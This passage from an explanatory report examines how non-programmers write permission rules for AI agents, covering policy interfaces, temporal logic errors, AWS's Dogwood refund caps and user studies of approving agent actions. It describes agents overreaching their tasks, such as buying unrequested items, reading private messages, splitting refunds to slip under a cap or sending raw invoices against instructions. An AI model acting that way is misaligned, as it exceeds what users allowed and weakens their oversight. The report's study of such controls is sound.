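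| Template | Whatever fits a prepared sentence | Dropped conditions if the template is narrow, excessive access if it is broad |
| Grid | Who may do what to which item | Dropped conditions and purposes, clicks on the wrong square |
| Graph | Usually nothing new, since it displays existing rules | Misread colours and lines |

A template is a sentence with gaps that show what a rule needs. In a tool by Johnson and colleagues, which Jayasundara and colleagues describe, an administrator could fill in `{Internal Users} can {Action} {Resource}` to write "Database administrators can read database record fields". The first gap accepts only internal users. Policy authors could also create their own templates, which some participants in Johnson's study thought made the tool too flexible. If someone replaced `{Internal Users}` with `{Subject}`, an administrator could mistakenly give outsiders access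 to customer data.

Whoever writes the template decides which mistakes remain possible. An engineer at the shop could offer "The agent may refund up to `{amount}` on orders up to `{number}` days old". With that template, the manager could not forget the age limit. But if the template had no gap for a supervisor's approval, the manager would have to leave out the exception or ask for a new template.

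Free text avoids this limit, at least until software has to interpret it. SPARCLE, a policy workbench by Karat, Brodie and colleagues, accepted privacy rules written as sentences. Its parser looked first for the parts that are hard to find (conditions, obligations and purposes) and then for the users, data and actions. Jayasundara and colleagues report a score of 0.96 for this method, where 1 means the software found every part and added no false ones. The best score they list for another common type of parser, which analyses how the words in a sentence depend on each other, is 0.57. The two scores come from different collections of text, so the real gap between the methods may be smaller.

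SPARCLE did so well partly because its users wrote in a restricted form of English. Grammar rules designed for "The doctor can read the patient's record" may fail on "Patient's record can only be read and written by the doctor". Without restrictions, people vary their sentences a great deal. Jayasundara and colleagues cite a collection of access rules in which only 34.4% of the sentences fitted four patterns that other researchers had identified as the most common. A high score also shows only that the software correctly identified the parts of a sentence. If the manager forgot to mention supervisors, even a perfect parser would produce a rule without them.

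In a grid with people on one side and files on the other, an author can see at a glance who has access to what, but there is no place for a condition such as "if the patient agrees". Large grids also make it easy to click a neighboring square by mistake when following a long row across the screen.

VisABAC, a tool by Morisset and Sanchez, shows graphically how rules combine. Each rule is a circle inside a larger circle that represents the policy. The circles turn green for "permit" and red for "deny", with patterned colours if information is missing. In one example, a policy for medical records denies access if the patient disagrees, and otherwise permits it if the hospital or the surgeon agrees. The user can set each of these facts to true, false or unknown and watch the decision change.

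Morisset and Sanchez tested the circles on 32 people, mostly computer science undergraduates who had not studied this type of policy. Half saw only the text of each policy and a list of decisions, and the other half also saw the circles. Participants had to change the facts until a policy gave a specified decision, such as "deny". They did not write any rules.

The group with the circles was somewhat faster, with an average time of 8.58 compared with 10.38 for the other group, after adjustment for each person's speed on an earlier question. This is a small to medium effect (*d* = 0.44), and with only 16 people in each group, it could easily be due to chance. Each group gave eight wrong answers, yet about three-quarters of the people who used the circles said they felt more confident with them. Extra confidence without extra accuracy could be a drawback for a company, because a confident manager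 has less reason to have someone else check the policy.

Jayasundara and colleagues also criticise the line styles VisABAC uses to show how a policy combines its rules, because the styles for "deny unless permit" and "permit unless deny" look almost the same. "Deny unless permit" refuses a request that no rule covers, while the other allows it, so a user who confuses them will misunderstand the default.

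### From files to refunds

The findings on defaults and conflicts should apply fairly well to AI agents, whose policies also have defaults and conflicting rules. The displays will be harder to adapt. The file server in the 2009 experiment had about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders, so a grid needs about 250,000 squares for each action, and the policy author can hide most of them. Whether an agent may issue a refund depends on the amount, the age of the order and a supervisor's approval. For amounts up to $10,000 in one-cent steps, ages up to 365 days, and approval either present or absent, there are 730 million combinations for one agent and one tool. A grid could show that the agent may use the refund tool, but not that the limit is $500.

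VisABAC's approach suits such rules better, because the user enters the facts of a case and sees the decision. But every fact in VisABAC is true, false or unknown, so to include the refund limit, an engineer would have to replace the amount with a statement such as "the refund is within the limit". The manager could then no longer see whether a refund of exactly $500 passes.

Recipients fit into a grid more easily, provided the company knows them in advance. The grid for an agent that sends orders to suppliers could have one row for each supplier. However, if an email is addressed to both an approved supplier and a stranger, the manager couldn't tell from a green square for one and a red square for the other whether the agent may send it.

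Purposes are harder still. A form could include a purpose field, so that the manager can permit late refunds only for faulty goods. The field would keep the manager from leaving out that condition, but the stated purpose, like the age of an order, is only as reliable as whoever supplies it.

It is also uncertain how well the results apply to domain experts. The experiments on grids and graphs tested students, mostly from technical subjects, and the trials with scientists involved eight people in all.

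The tasks also left out part of the expert's job, which is deciding what the policy should achieve. The students knew from the start that Jana should have access, and the scientists received a finished specification. Brostoff and colleagues acknowledge that they had not studied novices who set their own policy goals. The shop manager has to set those goals before opening any tool, and may not think about supervisors until a customer with a 120-day-old order complains.

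## How well do non-programmers write rules with conditions, order and time?

People who have never programmed can quickly learn to write simple "if this, then that" rules. Rules about time and order are much harder. In a 2022 study, students who had just taken lessons in a formal language for such rules got 47% of their translations from English wrong, and researchers who already knew the language got 28% wrong. A shop needs this kind of rule to set a daily limit on refunds, which it may want because an agent can split one large refund into several small ones.

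### If it rains, close the window

The best evidence on untrained people comes from home automation. In trigger-action programming, a user picks a trigger and an action, as in "If it starts to rain, close the window". Services such as IFTTT ("if this, then that") brought it to millions of people.

Blase Ur and colleagues used surveys and experiments to test whether ordinary people can use trigger-action rules (Brown University, 2014). They found that these rules could express most of what people wanted from a smart home. IFTTT's users had already shared 67,169 of them, many unique. In a usability test with 226 people, those without programming experience quickly learned to write rules with several triggers or several actions. An operations manager should therefore be able to handle the "and" and "or" in the refund rule, although a mistake in a lighting rule does less harm than one in a refund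 rule.

Later studies found less obvious problems with the simple format. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, distinguish events, which happen at one moment, such as rain starting, from states, which last, such as rain falling. Actions differ in a similar way, since sending an email is over at once but a light stays on. For example, "If it is raining, turn on the hall light" leaves unclear whether the light should go off when the rain stops. In their two user studies, people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when they wrote rules for a given behaviour.

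The manager's phrase "unless a supervisor has approved" has the same problem. Suppose a supervisor approves a refund at 10:00 and withdraws the approval at 10:20, and the agent tries to issue the refund at 10:25. The refund may go ahead if the rule treats approval as an event, which has happened, but not if it treats approval as a state, which has ended.

Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, identified ten classes of bugs involving the order in which rules run, timing, and wrong expectations about what the system does. They showed prewritten rules, half of them faulty, to 153 people online and asked what would happen. For most of the ten classes, participants were worse at predicting the behaviour when the rules had a bug. This is a problem for any company that relies on a compliance officer to spot mistakes by reading a finished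 policy, because faulty rules are usually harder to understand.

Users who find a bug may still be unable to fix it. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had 30 people debug faulty rules in a simulated home, for a total of 84 hours. Without extra help, participants often failed to repair the rules.

Software can find some of these mistakes by itself, such as two rules that contradict each other. But Palekar (2019) points out that other mistakes depend on what the user meant. If someone writes "if the light turns on" and forgets to add "and it is after 6pm", the shorter rule is still logical. The dropped conditions in permission forms are mistakes like this.

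### Stating the result instead of the steps

Users may do better if they describe the result they want and let software work out the rules. The rule "If it starts to rain, close the window" fails when someone opens the window during a storm, because the rain has already started. The user could add a second rule for that case, but would have to think of it first. The sentence "The window should never be open while it is raining" covers both cases.

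In *AutoTap* (2019), Zhang, He and colleagues presented a system that lets users describe the behaviour they want in statements called properties. They chose the kinds of property after a user study of what people wanted to express. AutoTap translates each property into linear temporal logic, a formal language, then either writes trigger-action rules that satisfy it or repairs the user's existing ones. In a second study, novices were significantly more likely to express some, but not all, desired behaviours correctly with AutoTap than by writing rules. Users can still state the wrong property.

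Permission policies already resemble properties in that a forbid rule excludes a whole class of actions whenever they come up, whereas a trigger-action rule makes a device do something at a particular moment. A manager who writes "Never refund more than $500" doesn't have to imagine every way an agent might issue a larger refund. Simple refund limits may therefore be easier to write than the results on trigger-action rules suggest. Those results are more relevant to rules that depend on what happened earlier.

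### Experts who program in their own field

Home automation studies mostly tested people with no special knowledge of the task. Spreadsheet users are a better comparison for domain experts, because accountants, actuaries and managers write formulas about their own work, usually without training in programming.

In a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould, nine highly experienced spreadsheet developers each built three spreadsheets from written problems. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors, and every developer made at least one error. On average, the developers were "quite confident" that their work was accurate. Raymond Panko, who reviewed the research on spreadsheet errors, reports another experiment in which participants' own estimates implied that about 18% of their spreadsheets were wrong, when 81% were.

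Panko also combined published audits of spreadsheets and arrived at a weighted average of 94% with errors. That figure is easy to misread. It is the share of spreadsheets with at least one error, so it depends heavily on their size. If each formula has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, then the probability that a spreadsheet with *n* formulas contains an error is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

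Panko puts the error rate for lines of computer code at between one in 50 and one in 20. At those rates, a spreadsheet with 50 formulas would have a 64% to 92% chance of containing an error, and a permission policy with ten rules would have an 18% to 40% chance. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the error rate for permission rules, but they give a reason to keep policies short.

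Powell, in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, warns against applying error rates from laboratory experiments uncritically to spreadsheets in use, because the conditions differ. A working spreadsheet may have had years of corrections or hasty changes. Applying the rates to permission policies is even harder to justify. A spreadsheet shows a number straight away, and an accountant may notice that a total looks wrong, but a new permission rule shows nothing until an agent makes a call.

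The misplaced confidence is more likely to carry over to domain experts. Both experienced developers and the Facebook users showed it, so expertise in the subject doesn't seem to prevent it.

### What trained people misread in temporal logic

Ordinary logic describes a single moment. Temporal logic adds terms for how things change over time, so a rule can require something to hold always, or until something else happens. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the language AutoTap uses, treats time as a single sequence of steps. Engineers use it to check designs and plan robots' movements.

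Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how well people understand linear temporal logic (LTL). They had heard a roboticist make a mistake while explaining LTL at a research talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, had noticed. LTL has few operators, but the meaning of each differs slightly from everyday English.

| Operator | Exact meaning | Common mistake |
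|---|---|---|
| always *x* | *x* holds now and at every later step | Leaving it out, so that the rule covers only one step |
| eventually *x* | *x* holds at least once, now or later | Assuming that it refers to the first time *x* holds |
| next *x* | *x* holds at the next step | Applying a condition to the wrong step |
| *x* until *y* | *y* happens at some point, and *x* holds up to then | Thinking that *y* may never happen, or that *x* must stop when *y* starts |

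Greenman and colleagues first had 90 students write and answer questions, then used the most revealing questions in three later rounds. Those rounds involved 57 students in an applied logic course, 29 researchers who had seen LTL before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about simple things such as red, green and blue lights.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
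|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Turn an English sentence into a formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

Writing was about twice as error-prone as reading. The most common writing mistake was leaving out "always". In a shop, this would make the rule "whenever a customer asks for a refund, check the order" apply only at the first moment. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 also misunderstood "until", thinking that "*x* until *y*" could be true even if *y* never happened.

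In one question, participants had to write a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one step. Fifteen students and two researchers in formal methods, a field that uses mathematics to check software, wrote in effect, "At some point the red light is on, and from the next step it is never on again." This is wrong, although it sounds right, because the light could come on three times and the third time would fit the description. A rule written this way to limit a customer to one refund would allow any number of refunds, as long as they eventually stopped.

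Some errors came from English rather than logic. The 57 students gave 18 answers that translated a reasonable reading of the sentence, but not the one the researchers intended. "Blue will turn on", for example, could mean that the light must be off first. One version of the formal language used "after" for the next step, and some students wrote "red after green" as they would in English. The software accepted the formula but gave it a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator `next_state`, which seemed to help.

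The participants answered abstract questions without software to test their formulas, so they might have done better at work. But most had already had several lectures and some practice, which is more training than a compliance officer is likely to get. An officer who writes rules in English doesn't need formulas, but still has to say exactly when a condition begins and ends.

### Three $400 refunds

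Suppose the shop's agent may issue refunds of up to $500. A customer asks for $1,200, and the agent sends three refunds of $400. The rule allows all three because it applies to each tool call separately. The manager therefore adds a second rule, "No more than $1,000 in refunds per day." The first two refunds total $800, and the third would bring the total to $1,200, so the new rule should block it.

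Cedar can't add up earlier refunds, but Dogwood, the extension that AWS released in August 2026, can. Dogwood looks backwards from the current call instead of forwards as LTL does. Its operators can require that something happened within a certain period, that a condition has held since some event, or that a count or total stays below a limit. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* offers to translate a company's written rules into Dogwood, "whatever your technical background". Following AWS's examples, the manager's cap could look like this:

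```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  exists (requested: Long). (
    (sum refund for (refund: Long), (moment: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.customer_id: context.input.customer_id,
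          input.amount: refund
        } && tp(moment)
      )
    )) == requested && requested > 1000
  )
};
```

The rule adds up the customer's refund requests from the last 24 hours, including the current one, and blocks the call if the total is over $1,000. The manager's sentence did not mention customers, 24 hours or requests. A person or translation software had to choose these details, and each choice changes which refunds go through.

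| What the manager must settle | Test case | Last refund under each reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whose total? | Three customers receive $400 each | Per customer: allow. Whole shop: refuse |
| Over what window? | A customer receives $800 at 11pm on Monday and asks for $400 at 1am on Tuesday | Calendar day: allow. Past 24 hours: refuse |
| Do refused attempts count? | The agent tries to refund $900, which the $500 limit blocks, then tries $400 | Only paid refunds: allow. Every attempt: refuse |

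AWS's post similarly advises people writing such rules to name whose actions the rule counts, state the period, and say whether they mean attempts or outcomes. They should also make clear whether the threshold itself is included, since "more than three" and "at least three" differ by one action. The rule above uses `>`, so it allows a total of exactly $1,000, but `>=` would not.

It isn't obvious whether refused attempts should count towards the cap. If they do, an agent that types $5,000 instead of $50 could stop a customer from getting any refund for a day. If only completed refunds count, several requests sent at once can get past the cap, as with the three simultaneous transfers in AWS's earlier example. The best option is probably to count each refund as soon as the Gateway authorises it and to ignore refused ones.

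AWS's pages contradict each other on whether the word `request` does this. The post on authoring says it covers every attempt, even those the Gateway denied. *Authoring temporal policies*, part of the product documentation, says the system records a `request` only for an authorised call and records a denied call as an `error`. A manager who has decided that refused attempts should not count can't tell from these pages whether the rule above does what they want. They would have to test it with a $900 refund followed by a $400 one.

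Dogwood can't enforce some of the manager's choices. Its time windows slide with the clock, so a total that resets at midnight needs another control. It can't check the day of the week, so it can't enforce "no refunds at weekends". The running total also covers only one session. According to AWS, adding or changing a temporal rule ends the active sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. If the manager corrected a typing error in the cap at noon, customers who had already received $1,000 that morning could receive another $1,000 in the afternoon.

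Rules about history also lose one of Cedar's main advantages, automated analysis that can reason about every possible request. InfoQ reports that this analysis does not work on temporal conditions. Other companies may face the same trade-off. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains that the chipmaker NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for its agent software partly because computers can reliably compare Cedar policies, and partly because Cedar offers a path to temporal ones. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a newer AWS service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that violate a company's policies.

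### Mistakes in AWS's own example

Nobody seems to have tested how well domain experts, or anyone else, write Dogwood rules. But AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a tutorial by a product manager and two engineers, gives seven requirements from an imaginary bank's compliance team and a rule for each. Several of the printed rules do not match their requirements.

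| Requirement | Printed rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may trade only in a portfolio listed in the client's profile | Compares profile numbers and ignores portfolio numbers | A trade in another client's portfolio can pass |
| The agent must have checked the market price within the last minute | Requires a check within 30 seconds | A 45-second-old price fails |
| Trades in one session may total at most $60,000 | Adds up the cost entered in price look-ups | Trades do not count towards the cap |
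| The agent may not trade after 15 minutes without contact with the advisor | Permits trades *unless* there was contact in the last 15 minutes | The agent may trade only when the advisor is away |

The first of these rules would not stop the attack that AWS says it prevents, in which someone tricks the agent into using another client's portfolio. The last one reverses the requirement, apparently because "unless" reads naturally in a sentence about losing access. A check against the schema might catch the third rule, if the price tool has no input called `cost`, but it would not catch the last one, which is valid under the schema.

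The rules also fail as a set because all of them are permit rules, and a call needs only one matching permit. The tutorial's fifth rule permits any trade under $25,000 without approval, so a $15,000 trade goes through even if the agent never checked the price, never opened the client's profile and has already traded $500,000 that day. To make every requirement binding, the engineers would have had to put all the conditions into one permit rule or write the limits as forbid rules.

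People who knew Cedar well wrote the tutorial, yet it contains the kinds of mistake that the studies found in students and home users: a misplaced condition, a confusion about time, and a failure to see how rules combine. The tutorial is not an experiment, though, and its code may have had less checking than code in a real bank. A compliance officer who compared each rule with its requirement might have noticed that one used 30 seconds instead of a minute, but would have needed to know how Cedar combines permits to see that the $60,000 cap could never stop a $15,000 trade.

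## Do rules set by non-engineers keep an AI agent within its task?

People who set their own rules for an AI agent can end up with less protection than people who set none. In an August 2026 experiment with 113 people outside the software industry, participants who wrote rules in advance blocked about 40% of the agent's actions that went beyond its task, while those who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60%. Few of the rules allowed such actions outright. Participants usually chose rules that made the agent ask first, and they usually approved its requests.

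### An assistant's day in 18 actions

For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan recruited adults in the United States through UserTesting, an online research service, and excluded people who worked in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant over one simulated day while it sorted out an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The session took about 11 minutes, and the assistant had no access to real accounts.

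The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had asked for.

Thirty-four people allowed or refused every action themselves. Another 44 had help from automated review, in which a language model let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The remaining 35 set their own rules before the day began, choosing "Do it automatically" (allow), "Ask me first" (ask) or "Never" (never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell into none of the categories and ran automatically.

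| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead under all three designs.

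The rules cut the number of requests by about 40% but saved little time. Participants spent an average of 98 seconds answering requests and about 31 seconds setting the four rules. Their total was 13 seconds shorter than for people who approved everything, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yan expects the saving to grow over a longer period, because people set the rules only once.

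### What happened after "Ask me first"

The 35 rule-writers set 140 rules between them. They chose "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. Each person faced seven cases of overreach, for a total of 245.

| Rule that covered the action | Cases of overreach | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
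| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. The rules worked exactly as written, so even perfect enforcement would not have changed the result.

People who had set rules were also more likely to approve each of the seven actions than people under the other two designs.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated review | Own rules, set to "ask" |
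|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

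The last column is slightly misleading because it leaves out the people who chose "never" and would presumably have refused, but there were too few of them to explain the gap. For the travel insurance, 19 of the 31 rule-writers who saw the request approved it. Even if the other four had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 35% among people who were asked to approve every action.

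Yan could not determine why the rule-writers approved more. People who have set rules may assume that any request that still reaches them has already passed some check. The wording may also have mattered. Before the simulated day, all participants answered questions about similar actions, which were described as ones the user had not requested. The later approval requests used neutral wording, such as "Read your recent bank transactions". In 56 cases, a rule-writer had answered "never" to the earlier question but then chose an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases they approved the action when it came up.

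Approving overreach wasn't necessarily a mistake, because Yan counted any action the day's tasks didn't call for as overreach, even if the participant was happy to have it done. Thirty of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant call the airport, and most of them probably thought it was a good idea. The 40% figure measures how well people kept the agent to its task, not how often they got what they wanted. The rules did no better on that second measure either, since outcomes matched people's earlier answers about as often with their own rules as with automated review.

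The rule-writers felt as much in control as everyone else. Their confidence was misplaced, like that of the Facebook users and spreadsheet developers in older studies.

### Private information, where "never" would have cost nothing

"Ask" was a sensible choice for three of the four categories (spending, sending and deleting) because each included both required actions and overreach. Spending, for example, covered the ride that participants needed as well as insurance and a lounge pass that they had not requested. "Never" would have left them without a ride, and with "allow" the agent would have bought all three.

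With private information, by contrast, the assistant tried to read the user's bank transactions and private messages when it needed neither for the day's tasks. A "never" rule would have blocked both attempts without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose it. Another 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow".

The 23 people who chose "ask" received 46 requests in total and approved 32. The two who chose "allow" let through another four actions. If all 35 had chosen "never", these 36 actions would have failed, and the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 40% to 54%, about the same as with automated review.

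The participants didn't know any of this when they set the rule. As far as they knew, the assistant might need to read a message to find a dinner address, so keeping the option open was reasonable. Yan describes the problem as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. The participants' answers to the earlier questions support this. In 22 cases, a participant had answered "never" to both questions about a category, or "allow" to both, which suggests a firm view, but only 11 of those cases led to the matching rule.

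Choosing "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" only postpones the decision, though it can look like a cautious compromise. Yan suggests that the interface should show people which actions would come back to them, and how often, before they choose "ask". With the same preview, an operations manager might see that "ask" would have sent 60 of last month's refunds to a supervisor, and prefer to set rules for some such refunds in advance.

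### What the experiment can't settle

The four categories were very broad, so people may have chosen "ask" because none of the rules fitted, not because they disliked committing themselves. A more detailed rule would not necessarily have helped. No spending limit could have allowed the necessary $35 ride and blocked the insurance and the lounge pass, because each of those cost less. The participants would have needed a rule about what the money was for, such as "only transport that I asked for".

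The experiment also can't show whether it matters who writes the rules. The three groups differed in when they made decisions, which actions they saw and how much they had to do. To isolate the effect of authorship, Yan would have needed another group that used the same four categories with rules written by someone else.

The website first assigned people to the three designs at random, but Yan later added participants only to the group that wrote its own rules, because it was too small. This probably did not cause the result. Among participants assigned at random, the rule-writers did even worse, blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything. That estimate is rough because it includes only 16 rule-writers.

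Finally, no one could lose money or have their messages read. People might be more careful with their own bank accounts, or less careful after hundreds of requests.

### Do people read what they approve?

Evidence from people who use agents at work suggests that they become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse.

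Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so that number alone doesn't show that users are careless. The practitioners also reported firm limits, and 62% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data. But they were predicting their own behavior, and many of Yan's participants abandoned similar limits within minutes.

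Better approval requests can help keep an agent within its task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the reader knows what the agent did earlier. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, and the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoices.

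The researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups of 20. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
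| The same facts, with a sentence explaining the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The sentence about the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could be due to chance. That sentence made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests and took twice as long as with a short description. Half of the requests were bad, so people were also expecting them, and a supervisor who sees one a month would probably be less alert.

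These results suggest that the shop's supervisor should see more than the question "Refund $400 to this customer?" The request could also include the rule that triggered it and the fact that the customer has already received two $400 refunds that day.

### Narrower rules at the moment of decision

People may be more willing to commit to a rule when it is narrow and they have a real case in front of them. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tested this with ConLeash, software that offers several permissions, some broader than others, whenever an agent asks for approval. If the agent wants to search a sales folder, for example, the user can permit searches of one file or of the whole folder. ConLeash then allows later searches within that limit and asks again about any others.

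Sixteen people completed some tasks with ConLeash and others with the usual choice between "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". Before the test, 13 of them said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of requests, and only three said they read requests carefully. They granted a lasting permission in 13% of their decisions with the usual buttons and in 46% with ConLeash, where each lasting permission had a limit. ConLeash could then approve 42% of the agent's tool calls without asking.

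In Yan's experiment, by comparison, only 19% of the rules decided anything in advance. The two studies used different tasks and different people, so this only weakly suggests that broad categories discourage people from deciding in advance. Li and colleagues recruited partly through university mailing lists, and more than half of their participants used AI agents every day. Their results also don't show that people refused the right things. When an agent goes beyond a ConLeash limit, the user gets another request and can approve it as readily as Yan's participants did.

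The participants also wrote limits for an agent in plain English, such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is an American tax form). ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 limits. The other three were too vague for the software. One was "don't touch my photos", where "touch" could mean open, move, edit or delete.

### Matching tools to everyday categories

A rule such as "never delete anything" works only if the software can identify which tools can delete things, and tool names often don't make this clear. In a shop, a tool called `update_order` might correct an address, cancel an order or do both. In the experiment, Yan assigned every action to its category by hand, so the participants' rules always applied to the right actions. A separate test measured how well a language model could assign the categories.

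Yan collected 538 tools from 36 connectors and chose 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled what each tool could do, such as read, send, spend or delete. They also recorded whether it handled sensitive data and whether it affected other people, money or the physical world. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, then labelled the tools from their names, descriptions and lists of inputs. Yan used 20 tools to improve the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it.

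The model's action labels exactly matched the human labels for 69.0% of the 100 unseen tools. It got the main action right for 90.0%, which means many of its errors involved a secondary ability, such as deleting records with a tool that mainly edits them. Simpler methods did much worse. Searching for keywords such as "delete" exactly matched the human labels for 43.3% of all 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the model.

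To see how these errors would affect a user's rules, Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools in the blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model's confidence was usually high even when it was wrong. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, the action labels for five of them varied between runs.

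These rates come from a deliberately difficult set of tools, so a typical agent might make fewer errors, but Yan did not test tools with intentionally misleading descriptions. Even with a better model, labelling whole tools would be too coarse for some of them. A general database tool, for example, can look up an order or erase it, depending on the inputs, and one label can't distinguish the two calls.

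A company can avoid relying on the model's guesses more easily than a consumer can, because an engineer can check the labels once for each tool. This is manageable for an agent with 20 tools, and the manager can then write rules in everyday categories.

### Letting software learn the rules

If people dislike committing to rules, software could try to infer the rules from their earlier decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this for personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people recruited online to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with which tools, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. For each item, participants could choose to always share it, share it once, withhold it once or never share it.

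Participants shared more data than the tool needed. Some requests included unnecessary items, and 97% of participants agreed to share at least one. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought the tool needed it, and 38% of the time even when they recognised that it didn't.

Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict these decisions. It gave a language model a person's earlier choices, some personal details such as age and attitude to privacy, and recommendations derived from people who had made similar choices. The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When the researchers accepted only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the system left about three-quarters of the decisions to the user.

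The 85.1% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that always shared would have been right 69% of the time. Without a person's earlier choices, the prediction system was right only 66.9% of the time. With a full history, it still shared about 15% of the data that people wanted to withhold. The test also included only "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the more than half of decisions in which participants had asked the assistant to check with them again next time. Those are probably the hardest to predict.

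A more basic problem is that the system learns what people approve, including their mistakes. If someone routinely shares unnecessary data, a system that accurately predicts their choices will share it too. Similarly, Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals at work may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Yan suggests a safer version, in which the system detects a pattern, proposes a narrow rule and waits for the user to confirm it.

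Choosing how far to extend a decision to later cases is also difficult. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test system and used it to compare six ways of involving users in permissions, with simulated users in three scenarios. User input could significantly improve privacy and security, but no design was best in every situation. According to Yan's summary, one design turns a single decision into a broader rule, and a rule that suits the first case may not suit a later one. If a supervisor approves a $60 refund for a faulty kettle bought 120 days ago, the reason could be the fault, the small amount or the customer's loyalty, and each would lead to a different rule.

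### Compliance and operations staff

None of these experiments included compliance or operations staff who write rules for a company's agent. Yan and Wu and colleagues studied members of the public, Hossain and colleagues volunteers from social media, and Li and colleagues a small group of people who already used agents. All of them made decisions about a single user's data or tasks rather than setting rules for a whole company.

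Company staff might set firm rules more readily than Yan's participants, who had to imagine what an unfamiliar assistant might do. The shop's operations manager can start from a written refund policy and check last year's refunds to see which cases are common. The manager also has to find someone to answer every request that an "ask" rule creates, which is a good reason to write fewer such rules.

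But the manager's original sentence already contains an "ask" rule. The phrase "unless a supervisor has approved" sends every refund on an order older than 90 days to a supervisor, so how strictly the age limit is applied depends on how carefully the supervisor reviews each request. The manager could reduce the supervisor's workload by settling the clearest cases in advance, for example by permitting late refunds under $50 for faulty goods and refusing any refund on an order more than a year old. The supervisor would then review only the remaining cases and have more time for each.

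## What happens if the rule stays in plain English and a model applies it?

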